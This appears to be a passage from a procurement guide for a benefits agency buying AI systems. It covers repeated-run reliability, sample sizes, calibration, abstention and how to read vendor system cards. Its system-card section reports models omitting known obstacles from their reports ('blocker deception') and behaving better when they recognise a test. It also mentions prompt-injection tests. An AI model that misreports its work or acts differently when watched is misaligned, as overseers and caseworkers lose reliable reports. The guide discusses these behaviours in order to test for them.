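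| Model | One run | All eight runs | All eight, if equally risky and independent | At least one of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69 | 44 | 5 | 87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | 31 | 4 | 82 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 44 | 13 | 0.1 | 76 |
| Kimi K3 | 29 | 0 | under 0.1 | 58 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28 | 18 | under 0.1 | 44 |

Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash score almost the same on a single run. But Gemini passed eight of the 45 tasks every time, while there was no task that Kimi passed every time. A firm could give Gemini those eight kinds of task with some confidence, but it would have to check all of Kimi's work.

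Steps within a task also depend on one another. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on jobs that require a series of calls to other software. The models passed 93 percent of single subtasks. If failures were independent, the subtask pass rates would predict 41 percent success on chains of 20 subtasks, but the models passed 74 percent of those that at least one model could pass.

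Wan and colleagues suggest two reasons. The first is that a model that copes with the early parts of a job tends to cope with the later ones. The second is that the graders checked the final result and the earlier steps it depended on, but not every step. The benefits agency should not count on the second reason if each step leaves something in a claimant's file that has to be right. If each of 20 steps succeeds 99 percent of the time within the full task, the whole task succeeds between 80 and 99 percent of the time, depending on how the failures overlap. If the failures are independent, the figure is 82 percent, which is a sensible planning assumption because it is close to the worst case. It can still be too optimistic if the vendor measured each step in isolation, because an early mistake can spoil the input to later steps.

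In 77 percent of the failures on those 20-step chains, the model left the records in the correct state but gave a wrong or incomplete final answer. A test of the claims system should therefore check both the record it creates and the letter it drafts.

### Whether reliability has kept pace with accuracy

The most systematic study so far, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each agent attempted each task five times. The tasks were 165 general-assistant problems from the GAIA benchmark and the 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench that remained after the researchers excluded 24 with errors.

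The evaluation used twelve measures. Four cover consistency, meaning whether repeated runs reach the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order and consume similar resources. Three cover robustness to failing tools, changed data formats and reworded instructions. Three compare the agent's stated confidence with its results, and two record how often it breaks rules and how badly.

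Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but reliability improved only a little. The reliability gains were moderate on the airline tasks and barely noticeable on GAIA, where Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* shows that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are no more reliable than their predecessors.

The outcome consistency measure gives consistent failure the same score as consistent success. For a task with success rate p, the score is (2p − 1)², so five successes in five attempts score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04, but five failures also score 1. In the tracker, the agent with the lowest accuracy, 17 percent, scores 0.80 for outcome consistency, while an agent with 71 percent accuracy scores 0.71. A buyer who required a high score on this measure alone could end up with a system that consistently fails. Pass^k avoids this problem because it counts only successes.

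The overall comparison with accuracy is also harder to interpret because the reliability score averages in robustness to faults. Most of the models were already near the maximum on robustness, so the score had less room to rise. The study also used only two benchmarks, with a single agent design for each. Rabanser and colleagues concede that a perfectly accurate model would be perfectly consistent, but no current model is close to perfect accuracy on realistic tasks.

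Later results are mixed. Wan and colleagues found that their 19 models were within seven points of each other on success in at least one of five runs (85 to 92 percent) but 44 points apart on success in all five (42 to 86 percent). The leading models' all-five rates were two to four points below their averages, while the small GPT-5.4-mini's was 26 points below. This seems to contradict Rabanser and colleagues, who found that small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. At least part of the difference comes from the measures, since a small model that fails the same tasks every time counts as consistent under Rabanser and colleagues' measure but not under a measure that requires success in all five runs. On harder work, even recent models vary a lot. *OpenGameEval* (2026), which tests programming inside a game engine, found that the rate of success in all five runs was about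 31 points lower than the rate of success in at least one.

Inconsistency also makes it hard to compare bidders. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) found an apparent advantage of Claude Opus 5 over Opus 4.8 that disappeared when the researchers repeated the comparison about a day later. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), the two leading models were five tasks apart out of 555 in the first round, so the researchers ran two more rounds to see whether the order would hold. A buyer choosing between close bids should also repeat the tests. The buyer should compare the bids case by case because, as *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) points out, even pass^k is an average and can hide tasks on which one system has become less dependable.

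The buyer should also count unfinished runs as failures. Across the four research tasks in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), 42 percent of the agent configurations finished in some runs but not in others. An average over completed runs alone would overstate the performance of an agent that often fails to finish.

### Rewording

Two claimants in the same position should get the same answer, even if one asks "Can I work while I'm on this?" and the other asks "What is the earnings limit?" Rabanser and colleagues measured this consistency by generating five paraphrases of each task and dividing the accuracy on the paraphrases by the accuracy on the original wording. Models differed more on this measure than in their handling of broken tools. The agent with the best overall reliability in the tracker scored 0.84, equivalent to accuracy falling from 90 percent to about 76 percent.

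However, a ratio of averages can miss changes that cancel out. If rewording makes ten correct answers wrong and ten wrong answers correct, the score is still a perfect 1. The agency should instead require a correct answer to every version of a question, for example: "For at least 90 of 100 questions, the system must answer all five wordings correctly." The wordings should come from real claimants where possible, since officers tend to phrase questions differently.

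Measures of text similarity are not an adequate substitute. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) compared answers to 15 questions about bird flu. GPT-5's answers were slightly more alike across reworded prompts (0.96) than across repeats of an identical prompt (0.93), and Gemini's scores were about 0.97 for both. The general meaning of the answers seems to have stayed consistent, but two letters that differ only in the earnings limit would also score as nearly identical, even though one of them would be wrong.

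### Limits on how bad failures can be

The agency's cost calculation showed why wrong refusals need their own limit. Averaging different kinds of failure causes the same problem in reliability scores. Rabanser and colleagues calculate a safety score by multiplying how often an agent breaks a rule by the severity of the breaches (0.25 for minor, 1 for severe) and subtracting the result from 1. An agent that commits a severe breach in 1 percent of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that commits a minor breach in 4 percent. They keep this score out of their overall average so that good results elsewhere cannot hide rare disasters, and they treat any decline in safety as a separate, hard constraint.

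*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), whose lead author is a former acting US Comptroller of the Currency, proposes an approval rule for financial firms. Under this rule, a firm sets minimum results before testing begins and reports each one separately. It can't approve an agent that fails a safety minimum, however good the agent's average is. For the claims system, the agency could list the failures it considers severe, such as stopping a payment to an eligible person or disclosing one claimant's records to another, and set a maximum rate for each.

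### Uptime and response time

A correct answer is no help if the service is down. Uptime of 99 percent allows about seven hours of outage in a 30-day month, and 99.9 percent allows 43 minutes. The percentage doesn't show when outages happen or how long each one lasts, so an agency whose caseworkers keep office hours should measure uptime during those hours and set a maximum length for any one outage. It should also count requests that time out or return an error as downtime, even if the vendor's status page shows the service as running.

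Response time requirements should limit slow answers as well as the average. A system that answers easy questions quickly can meet an average limit even if it is slow on hard ones, but it is less likely to meet a requirement such as "half of answers within 10 seconds and 99 percent within 30."

Buyers have to measure speed and accuracy in the same test, because a vendor can often trade one for the other. Huang and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra at five levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model works through a problem before answering. At the medium level, it passed 44 percent of audit tasks and averaged 8 minutes and $2.96 a task. At the maximum, it passed 71 percent but averaged 25 minutes and $8.27 a task. A vendor could win the contract with results from the maximum setting and then run the service at medium. The contract should therefore require the vendor to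 run the live service at the settings it used in the test.

### How many cases show that failures are rare

Suppose the agency will accept wrong refusals in fewer than 1 percent of drafts. It tests the system on 100 claims and finds none. If the true rate were 2 percent, the agency would still find none in 13 percent of such tests, so this result does not establish that the rate is below 1 percent.

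If a system's true failure rate is p, the chance that it handles n cases without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for p gives the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate, which is close to 3/n. So 100 cases without a failure show only that the rate is probably below 3 percent. Showing with the same confidence that it is below 1 percent takes 299 such cases, a figure that Process Excellence Network's *Pocket Stats, part 3* also calculates for factory inspection. A limit of 0.1 percent takes 2,995, according to the documentation for *reliability*, a software package for engineers.

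A buyer can allow some failures if it tests more cases. The number of cases n comes from a binomial equation, which Reliability Analytics Corporation provides as an online calculator:

1 − confidence = Σ C(n, i) · p^i · (1 − p)^(n − i), summed from i = 0 to the number of failures allowed

For a 1 percent limit at 95 percent confidence, one allowed failure requires 473 cases and two require 628. The larger tests cost more to grade, but they are fairer to good systems:

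| Cases | Failures allowed | Chance of passing if true rate is 0.5% | Chance of passing if true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 22% | 74% |
| 473 | 1 | 32% | 92% |
| 628 | 2 | 39% | 97% |

A system whose failure rate is half the allowed limit will usually fail all three tests. A vendor needs a wide margin to be fairly sure of passing, and a buyer who sets a tight limit with a small test may reject every bidder.

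The agency has to choose the plan before it sees any results. If it starts with 299 cases, finds one failure and then extends the test to 473, the chance of accepting a system that fails exactly 1 percent of the time rises from 5 to about 7.6 percent. The cases must also be a random sample of the work the system will do. ASTM's industrial standard for tests without failures (2023) assumes random selection, and without it the agency cannot apply the bound to next month's claims.

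### Why repeated runs are not new cases

Testing 300 different claims is more likely than running 30 claims ten times each to reveal a fault that affects only one kind of claim. Suppose the system always wrongly refuses one kind of claim, which makes up 2 percent of the total. A sample of 30 claims has a 55 percent chance of containing none of that kind, in which case none of the 300 runs will show the fault. With 300 different claims, the chance of missing it is about 0.2 percent.

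For estimates of an average, a standard correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per case and ρ is the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between cases. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* put ρ at 0.78 for one of its models. At that value, 60 cases run five times each (300 runs) give about as much information as 73 separate cases run once. Wan and colleagues had to allow for this because each model's 55 attempts at the longest chains came from only 11 simulated settings. Treating the attempts as independent would have made the margins of error about half as wide as they should be.

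Fifty test claims that differ only in name and date of birth are not much better for estimating the failure rate than one claim run fifty times. The agency should therefore spend most of its grading effort on claims that differ in substance, running each once, and run each claim in a smaller set eight times to measure consistency.

### When the tolerable rate is too low to test

Some failures are so harmful that even one in 100,000 cases would be too many. Showing directly that a system fails less often than that would take about 300,000 cases without such a failure. At 10,000 claims a month, the agency would need two and a half years of live work, and an officer would have to check every draft.

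If the failure can happen only in a recognizable situation, the agency can test that situation separately. Suppose a draft can stop an existing payment only when a claimant reports a change of address abroad, and one claim in 1,000 involves such a report. If 299 tests of such claims produce no failures, the agency can say with 95 percent confidence that the system mishandles fewer than 1 percent of them, and so fewer than one claim in 100,000 overall. The weakness of this method is that it assumes nothing else triggers the failure.

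A second check can also help, but the agency can't assume that the two error rates multiply. If the model makes a serious error in 1 percent of cases and a second model misses 1 percent of such errors, serious errors get through in one in 10,000 cases only if the two models fail independently, and the same unusual claim may well cause both to fail.

It is usually better to remove the system's ability to take the dangerous action. If the claims system has no permission to stop a payment, its error rate on stopping payments matters much less. The agency then has to test the permission settings, which are ordinary software and much easier to check exhaustively. Under the scale of autonomy that Hsu and colleagues propose, if an agent acts without approval, software must block every action outside its limits, and the agent must have a tested safe state to fall back on. At a lower tier, a person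 approves each important action. That is a safeguard only if the person catches errors, so they would test reviewers with planted mistakes and treat an agent whose reviewers approve everything as more autonomous than its label.

When the agency can neither block an action nor review it properly, it can limit the damage, for example by capping the amount the system may change or by delaying the change for a week so the claimant can object. If a single failure would be irreversible and intolerable, a person should keep doing that part of the job.

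## Requiring calibrated confidence and the ability to decline

Even if a person handles the riskiest part of the job, the agency still has to decide which of the remaining drafts a caseworker should read. With the earlier figures ($4 a review, 60 percent of errors caught, $400 an error), reviewing a draft is worth the money only if its chance of being wrong is above about 1.7 percent, or 4 / (0.6 × 400). If the system gave each draft a well-calibrated confidence figure, caseworkers could skip the drafts marked 99 percent and read those marked 90 percent.

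### Measuring calibration

Suppose officers grade 1,000 drafts and group them by the confidence the system stated. (The figures are invented.)

| Stated confidence | Drafts | Right | Share right | Gap | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 600 | 594 | 99% | 0 points | 0.010 |
| 90% | 300 | 255 | 85% | 5 points | 0.130 |
| 60% | 100 | 51 | 51% | 9 points | 0.258 |
| All drafts | 1,000 | 900 | 90% | 2.4 points | 0.071 |

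The two most common measures of calibration are in the bottom row. Expected calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share right, weighted by the number of drafts in each group:

ECE = Σ (drafts in group / all drafts) × |share right − average stated confidence|

Here it is 0.3 × 5 + 0.1 × 9, or 2.4 points. The Brier score is the average of (p − y)² over all drafts, where p is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right draft and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better on both measures.

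If caseworkers skip the 600 drafts marked 99 percent, the agency saves $2,400 in review costs. Six of those drafts are wrong, and reviewers would have caught three or four of them, so the expected loss is $1,440. But if only 95 percent of those 600 drafts were right, the loss would be $7,200. Expected calibration error would then be 4.8 points, which still sounds small. An agency that uses confidence scores to decide which reviews to skip therefore needs a separate limit on overconfidence in the highest-confidence drafts.

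A vendor can also achieve zero calibration error with confidence scores that aren't useful. If the system marked every draft 90 percent, its stated confidence would match its accuracy exactly, but caseworkers couldn't tell which drafts to check. The 400 least confident drafts from the system in the table contain 94 of the 100 errors, while any 400 drafts from a system that gave every draft the same score would contain about 40.

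The Brier score, where lower is better, does detect this, since the constant system scores 0.090 and the system in the table scores 0.071. However, the score also improves with accuracy alone. A system that is right 98 percent of the time and always states 98 percent confidence scores about 0.02, though its confidence figures are just as useless. A fair test compares a system of accuracy a with a(1 − a), the score it would get by always stating its average accuracy. The system in the table scores 21 percent lower than that.

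The agency should also fix the groups before testing. In a wide group, overconfident and underconfident drafts can cancel out.

### Coverage and accuracy together

No caseworker reviews the public chatbot's answers before claimants see them, so the chatbot has to decline questions it is likely to get wrong. Two numbers describe how well it does this. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and accuracy among answered cases is the share of those answers that are right.

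A vendor can easily meet either number alone, since a chatbot that declines everything makes no errors and one that answers everything has full coverage. The vendor can usually choose a point between these extremes by changing the confidence level below which the system declines. If the system in the table handled only the cases it marked 99 percent, it would have 60 percent coverage and 99 percent accuracy. If it also handled the cases marked 90 percent, it would have 90 percent coverage and about 94 percent accuracy.

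This system would fail a requirement for 98 percent accuracy and 70 percent coverage. To reach 70 percent coverage, it would have to answer 100 of the cases marked 90 percent, which would lower its accuracy to 97 percent. The vendor could meet the requirement only by improving the system's accuracy or its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

### How often leading models guess

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models independently of their developers, measures how often a model answers wrongly when it could have declined. Its AA-Omniscience test has 3,000 factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. According to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, each model takes the test once without tools, and another language model grades each reply as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted.

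The firm calls its measure the "hallucination rate", but "guessing rate" is a better description. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives the formula:

guessing rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

The denominator leaves out every question the model got right, so a rate of 59 percent does not mean that 59 percent of answers are wrong. The newsletter article *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* wrongly describes the rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers. It also reports that Gemini 3 Pro Preview had 54 percent accuracy and an 88 percent rate, which can't both be shares of the same total because they add up to more than 100 percent. The model was wrong on about 40 percent of the questions, which is 88 percent of the 46 percent it did not get right. The rate also doesn't capture lucky guesses, because they count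 as correct.

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports the 59 percent rate for GPT-6.2 Astra. The rates for Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's two Gemini models come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 is in the table for comparison because it has the highest accuracy.

| Model and effort setting | Guessing rate | Right, of all questions | Coverage | Right, of answers given |
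|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum | 59% | between 65% and 79% | 86–91% | 76–86% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum | about 57% | 79% | 91% | 87% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 50% | about 65% | 83% | 79% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 11% | 58% | 63% | 93% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 4% | 48% | 50% | 96% |

The last two columns are calculated from the published figures, counting partial answers as declined. Opus's accuracy and Fable's guessing rate are derived from their net scores, which Artificial Analysis (2025) defined as one point for a correct answer, minus one for an incorrect answer and zero for abstaining. In its November article, the firm gives no accuracy figure for GPT-6.2 Astra but ranks it second to Fable, so it falls somewhere between Opus and Fable.

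None of the five models would meet a requirement of 98 percent accuracy and 70 percent coverage on this test. This is weak evidence of how they would handle benefits questions, because the firm removed questions that had become too easy and the models could not look anything up, whereas the agency's chatbot would search its handbooks. The more useful finding for a buyer is that models of similar overall ability differ greatly in how they behave when they lack an answer.

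The rate also depends on the settings and the test. Gemini 4 Carbon guessed 4 percent of the time at medium effort and 11 percent at high effort. Gemini 4 Argon's rate was 15 percent in September, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). A month later, on a revised set of questions, it was 4 percent. A new version of a model can raise or lower the rate. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it fell from 92 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent with GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by four points. On the revised questions, the rate was 50 percent for GPT-6 Astra and 59 percent for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

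A low rate alone is not a good reason to choose a model either. In an earlier set of results from Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate of any model, at 1 percent, even though it is tiny by current standards.

Suppose two chatbots each answer 700 of 1,000 benefits questions correctly. The first has a guessing rate of 59 percent, so it answers 177 of the other 300 wrongly and declines 123. The second has a guessing rate of 4 percent, so it answers 12 wrongly and declines 288.

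| | First chatbot | Second chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, of answers given | 177 of 877 (20%) | 12 of 712 (1.7%) |
| Right, of answers given | 79.8% | 98.3% |
| Coverage | 87.7% | 71.2% |
| 98% right and 70% coverage | Fails | Passes |

These chatbots would rate equally under a requirement based on the number of right answers. The second declines 165 more questions and gives 165 fewer wrong answers, so it is the better purchase if a wrong answer is worse than having to telephone an official. It passes only narrowly, though, and a test of this size would not show with 95 percent confidence that its true error rate is below 2 percent.

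### Whether scoring teaches models to guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, argue that the usual way of scoring models is partly responsible for hallucinations. Their argument starts with initial training, when a model learns to predict text. Some facts, such as an obscure person's birthday, follow no pattern, so a model that has seen one only once has little basis for getting it right. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear just once, they expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

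AI models often guess when they should decline to answer, and the way benchmarks are scored helps explain why. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Any guess with some chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than declining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. Developers who tune their models to do well on such benchmarks end up with models that guess.

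OpenAI compared two of its own models on a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24 percent right and 75 percent wrong, and declined to answer 1 percent. gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22 percent right and 26 percent wrong, and declined to answer 52 percent. A ranking by accuracy would put o4-mini first, although it made almost three times as many errors.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold t in the question and giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for declining and a deduction of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model then gains on average by answering only if its probability of being right is above t. The deduction is 1 point for a threshold of 50 percent, 3 for 75 percent and 9 for 90 percent.

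A buyer can work out the threshold from its own costs. If a right answer saves the agency an $8 telephone call and a wrong one costs $72, the chatbot should answer only when it is at least 90 percent likely to be right, and the agency should deduct nine points for each error. The size of the deduction can change the ranking. Artificial Analysis deducts one point, which gives Fable 5.2 a score of 67, Carbon 54, Opus 5.5 48 and Argon 46. With a nine-point deduction, the same results would give Argon about 29, Carbon about 16, Fable about −29 and Opus about −91. This recalculation is somewhat unfair to the models that guess, because they might have declined more often if the instructions had stated the larger penalty.

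Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield objected to this argument in *The Conversation* (2025), saying that consumers would abandon a chatbot that declined 30 percent of their questions and that estimating uncertainty well takes extra computing. Developers would then have a commercial reason to keep models guessing, even if benchmarks stopped rewarding guesses. Xing accepts that the economics are different where errors are expensive, as they are for most buyers in regulated work.

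Calibration also depends on training rewards, which developers choose themselves. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani and colleagues trained models with a reward that combined correctness with a Brier score for stated confidence. Calibration improved greatly with little or no loss of accuracy, while training on correctness alone made calibration worse. This supports the claim that all-or-nothing scoring encourages overconfidence, and it means a developer can fix much of the problem without waiting for public benchmarks to change.

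No scoring rule helps when a model is confidently wrong. If the system is 97 percent confident that last year's earnings limit still applies, it will give that answer under any confidence threshold below 97 percent.

Whoever is right about the cause, the buyer's evaluation is also a scoring rule. If the benefits agency awards points only for correct answers, bidders will sensibly turn off whatever makes their systems decline to answer.

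### Where a confidence figure comes from

The easiest way to get a confidence figure is to ask the model for one. The model generates this figure as text, just like the rest of its answer, so the figure may have no connection to how the model reached that answer. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong et al., 2024) found that stated figures clustered between 80 and 100 percent and were usually too high.

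The results were worse on *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of very hard academic questions by Phan and colleagues. The models first tested all had calibration errors above 70 points, because nearly all their answers were confident and wrong. The test exaggerates the problem, since the organizers kept questions that leading models of the time had failed, and those models are now obsolete. Artificial Analysis still asks for a confidence score with each answer when it runs HLE-Diamond, a refined version of this exam, but the results it describes are accuracy scores, so a buyer can't tell from them whether a current model is better calibrated.

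Token probabilities, which a language model calculates for each possible next word or part of a word, are another kind of evidence of its confidence. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) shows that these probabilities were very well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after initial training, with an expected calibration error of 0.7 percentage points. The error rose to 7.4 points after the further training that turned the model into an assistant. Tian and colleagues found in *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) that the confidence stated by assistants of that period was often a better guide than their token probabilities.

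Token probabilities are harder to use outside multiple-choice questions because they measure how likely a particular wording is. "£10,000" and "ten thousand pounds" are the same answer, but the model splits the probability between them. A model that reasons at length before answering may also give its final token a probability close to 100 percent, because its reasoning has already stated the answer.

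Some products also do not provide token probabilities. In 2025, OpenAI's developer interface returned them for ordinary chat models but not for its reasoning models. Google's cloud service returned them for some Gemini models, and Anthropic's interface did not. Finished chat applications normally do not show them to staff. A buyer who wants token probabilities should confirm that the exact model and product can supply them, or run a model with downloadable weights. Stated confidence is available from almost any product, provided the integrator agrees to record it.

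A buyer can also run the same question several times and see how often the answers agree in meaning. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) develops a version of this method that groups answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread across the groups. The method needs no special access, but five runs cost about five times as much as one. It also can't detect an error that the model repeats every time, such as misreading a rule.

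Buyers need to check all these figures on their own cases. If a system's answers are consistently right 80 percent of the time when it states 95 percent confidence, the vendor can correct the stated figure with a conversion table, but no conversion will help if the system gives right and wrong answers the same confidence figures.

### From "acknowledge uncertainty" to a testable clause

The truthfulness terms in OMB's M-26-04 include a duty to "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". An agency can't test this as written. A chatbot that ended every reply with "this information may be incomplete" would arguably comply.

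The wording also leaves a gap. It describes uncertainty in the available evidence, but the benefits agency's main worry is a chatbot that gives the wrong earnings limit when the right one is in the handbook. Reliable information about the limit is complete, and the model has failed to use it. A clause for the chatbot should cover both situations. With figures for illustration only, it might read:

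1. The agency will test the live configuration on 1,000 in-scope questions, drawn at random from those claimants ask and withheld from the contractor.
2. At least 98 percent of the answers given must be correct and complete. The system must answer at least 70 percent of all the questions, and at least 60 percent of those from each claimant group listed in the schedule.
3. The agency will add 300 questions for which the approved sources lack the necessary fact or contradict each other. In at least 95 percent of these, the system must identify the gap or conflict and must not give a definite answer.
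4. A reply that gives a specific amount, date or conclusion counts as an answer, whatever warning comes with it.
5. The system must record a confidence figure for every answer. Among answers marked 95 percent or higher, the share that is correct may be no more than two points below the average stated confidence.
6. The Brier score must be at least 20 percent lower than the score from always stating the system's average accuracy.
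7. When the system declines, it must give the reason and tell the claimant where to get an answer.

The group minimum in item 2 prevents the vendor from reaching 98 percent by declining nearly every question from self-employed claimants. Item 4 prevents the vendor from counting hedged guesses as abstentions. Officers need to write the questions for item 3, because a random sample may contain very few questions of that kind.

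A system could pass all this and still be confidently wrong if the handbook is out of date, since its answers would match the approved source. Severe and minor errors also count equally toward the 98 percent figure, so the agency still needs its separate limits on severe ones. The confidence figures may stop being accurate when the rules or the questions change. If caseworkers using the claims system read only the less confident drafts, nobody will notice if the confident ones get worse, so the agency should keep checking a random sample of those too.

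### Whether people heed the warnings

The clause also measures only what the system displays, and people may not act on it. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When the system's answers began with first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with the system less and got more questions right, though they still accepted some of its wrong answers. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

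*What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) found that people trusted longer explanations more, even when the extra text did not make the answers more accurate. People were better at judging the answers when the wording of the explanation matched the model's internal confidence. A vendor that attaches a short warning to a long, fluent answer may therefore meet the clause without changing what claimants believe.

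The agency can test for this by showing claimants a mix of right and wrong answers, with and without the warnings, and asking what they would do next. A useful warning makes people check the wrong answers more often without discouraging them from using the right ones. For caseworkers, some of the errors planted to measure the catch rate should be in drafts marked 99 percent. If caseworkers catch 60 percent of errors overall but only 10 percent in those drafts, the confidence figure is making them less careful.

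## What vendors' documents can show

These tests require the agency's time and graders, and vendors offer free documents that seem to provide some of the same information. The best known are model cards and system cards, in which developers describe a model's or product's training, intended use, risks and test scores. The agency can use them to reject an unsuitable product and to plan its own tests, but they rarely contain a number that it could compare with its minimum requirement.

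### From model cards to system cards

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2019) proposed that each trained model come with a model card, a short document on its intended uses, test data and performance, with separate results for different groups of people and conditions of use. One example in the paper is a program that detects smiles in photographs. When it labelled a face as smiling, it was wrong much more often for older men than for other groups, a difference that an overall score would have hidden.

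A card like that suits a model with one narrow job. A language model has so many possible uses that its developer can't report an error rate for each. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, released in March 2023, dealt mainly with harmful uses and the safeguards against them. OpenAI withheld the model's size, architecture and training data from the technical report, citing competition and safety. Developers still withhold much of this. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the system card for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 as lengthy, but lists the model's parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed.

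Most buyers don't need the parameter count. Information about training data is more useful, because a model trained on a benchmark's questions can score well on them without being good at the task.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Alexander Wan, Klyman and colleagues, scored 13 developers on how much they disclose. The average was 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier, although part of the fall may reflect new indicators and newly included companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. IBM's score suggests that a buyer could more easily find out how the company trained and tested its models. Because the index measures openness, the score is not evidence that those models would make fewer errors on benefits claims.

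### Reading one card as a buyer

Suppose an integrator offers the benefits agency a chatbot and a claims system that both run on GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 3, 2026) is more than 70 pages long. About 50 of those pages cover alignment (whether the model behaves as people intend) and monitorability (how well people can detect misbehaviour, for example from the model's written reasoning), and about one page covers hallucinations.

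| What the agency needs to know | What the card covers | What the agency still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| How often are answers about benefits wrong? | Hallucinations in cases that users flagged | An error rate on claimants' questions |
| Does the model mislead people when its search fails? | A test with a broken search tool | The same test with the agency's handbooks |
| Can hidden instructions in a claimant's document take control of it? | Tests of prompt injection, the name for such attacks | A test that includes the integrator's filters |
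| Does it stay within its limits? | Tests of obeying restrictions and warnings | A test with the agency's permission settings |
| Does it decide the same claim the same way each time? | No heading in the first nine sections | Results from repeated runs |
| Does its stated confidence match its accuracy? | No heading in the first nine sections | Calibration results |

The card's one hallucination measure uses cases that users flagged, so it can't provide the error rate. These cases are not a random sample of questions, and users flag only the errors they notice. The contents of OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, again list only this measure under hallucinations.

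Other scores in system cards can make a product look worse than it is. For its December 2025 GPT-5.2 card, OpenAI tested for prohibited content using conversations that its existing models did not yet handle well, and it warned that the error rates did not represent average use. A buyer can use such scores to compare two models given the same test, but not to forecast how many failures its own staff will see.

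The most useful finding for the claims system comes from the card for the next model. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on that card, includes among its highlights that both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a page on this behavior, which it calls "blocker deception". If a payslip is unreadable and the draft decision doesn't mention it, the caseworker will see what looks like a complete assessment. The agency can check for this by including some unreadable payslips in its own test.

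According to Mowshowitz, GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognizing that it was being tested. OpenAI had already listed this "evaluation awareness" among the limitations of its alignment results for GPT-6 Astra. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, the card will make it look safer than it is in use. The same could happen in the agency's own trial, which is a reason to test with real claims in their usual format.

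### Version, settings and safeguards

A score helps only if the buyer knows which configuration produced it. In its August update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI explains that it ran safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings, because most people use those, and capability tests at the maximum setting, to find an upper bound. Both choices are reasonable, but the two sets of results describe different configurations, and the integrator may be selling a third. Scores can differ widely between configurations, as GPT-6 Astra's results on the audit tasks showed.

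For the GPT-5.6 preview, OpenAI instead published curves showing how scores changed with effort. These are much more useful because the agency can ask the integrator to mark the setting it uses on the curve. OpenAI also notes in the same card that the comparison figures for older models came from recent snapshots and might differ slightly from those in earlier cards. A model's name therefore does not fully identify what OpenAI tested, so the agency should also ask for the exact snapshot.

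Safeguards can also differ between products with the same underlying model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two configurations of one model. Fable, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the next version, with Mythos available only to organizations that apply for access. A hospital laboratory that buys Fable should not rely on a biology score measured on Mythos.

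Developers also correct their cards after publication, so a bidder who quotes one should give the date of the edition. Two days after Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it changed "Mythos" to "Fable" on several figures. It also corrected the effort level at which Fable did best on Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business, from "max" to "high". A model's score at maximum effort is therefore not always its best.

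### What US agencies must request

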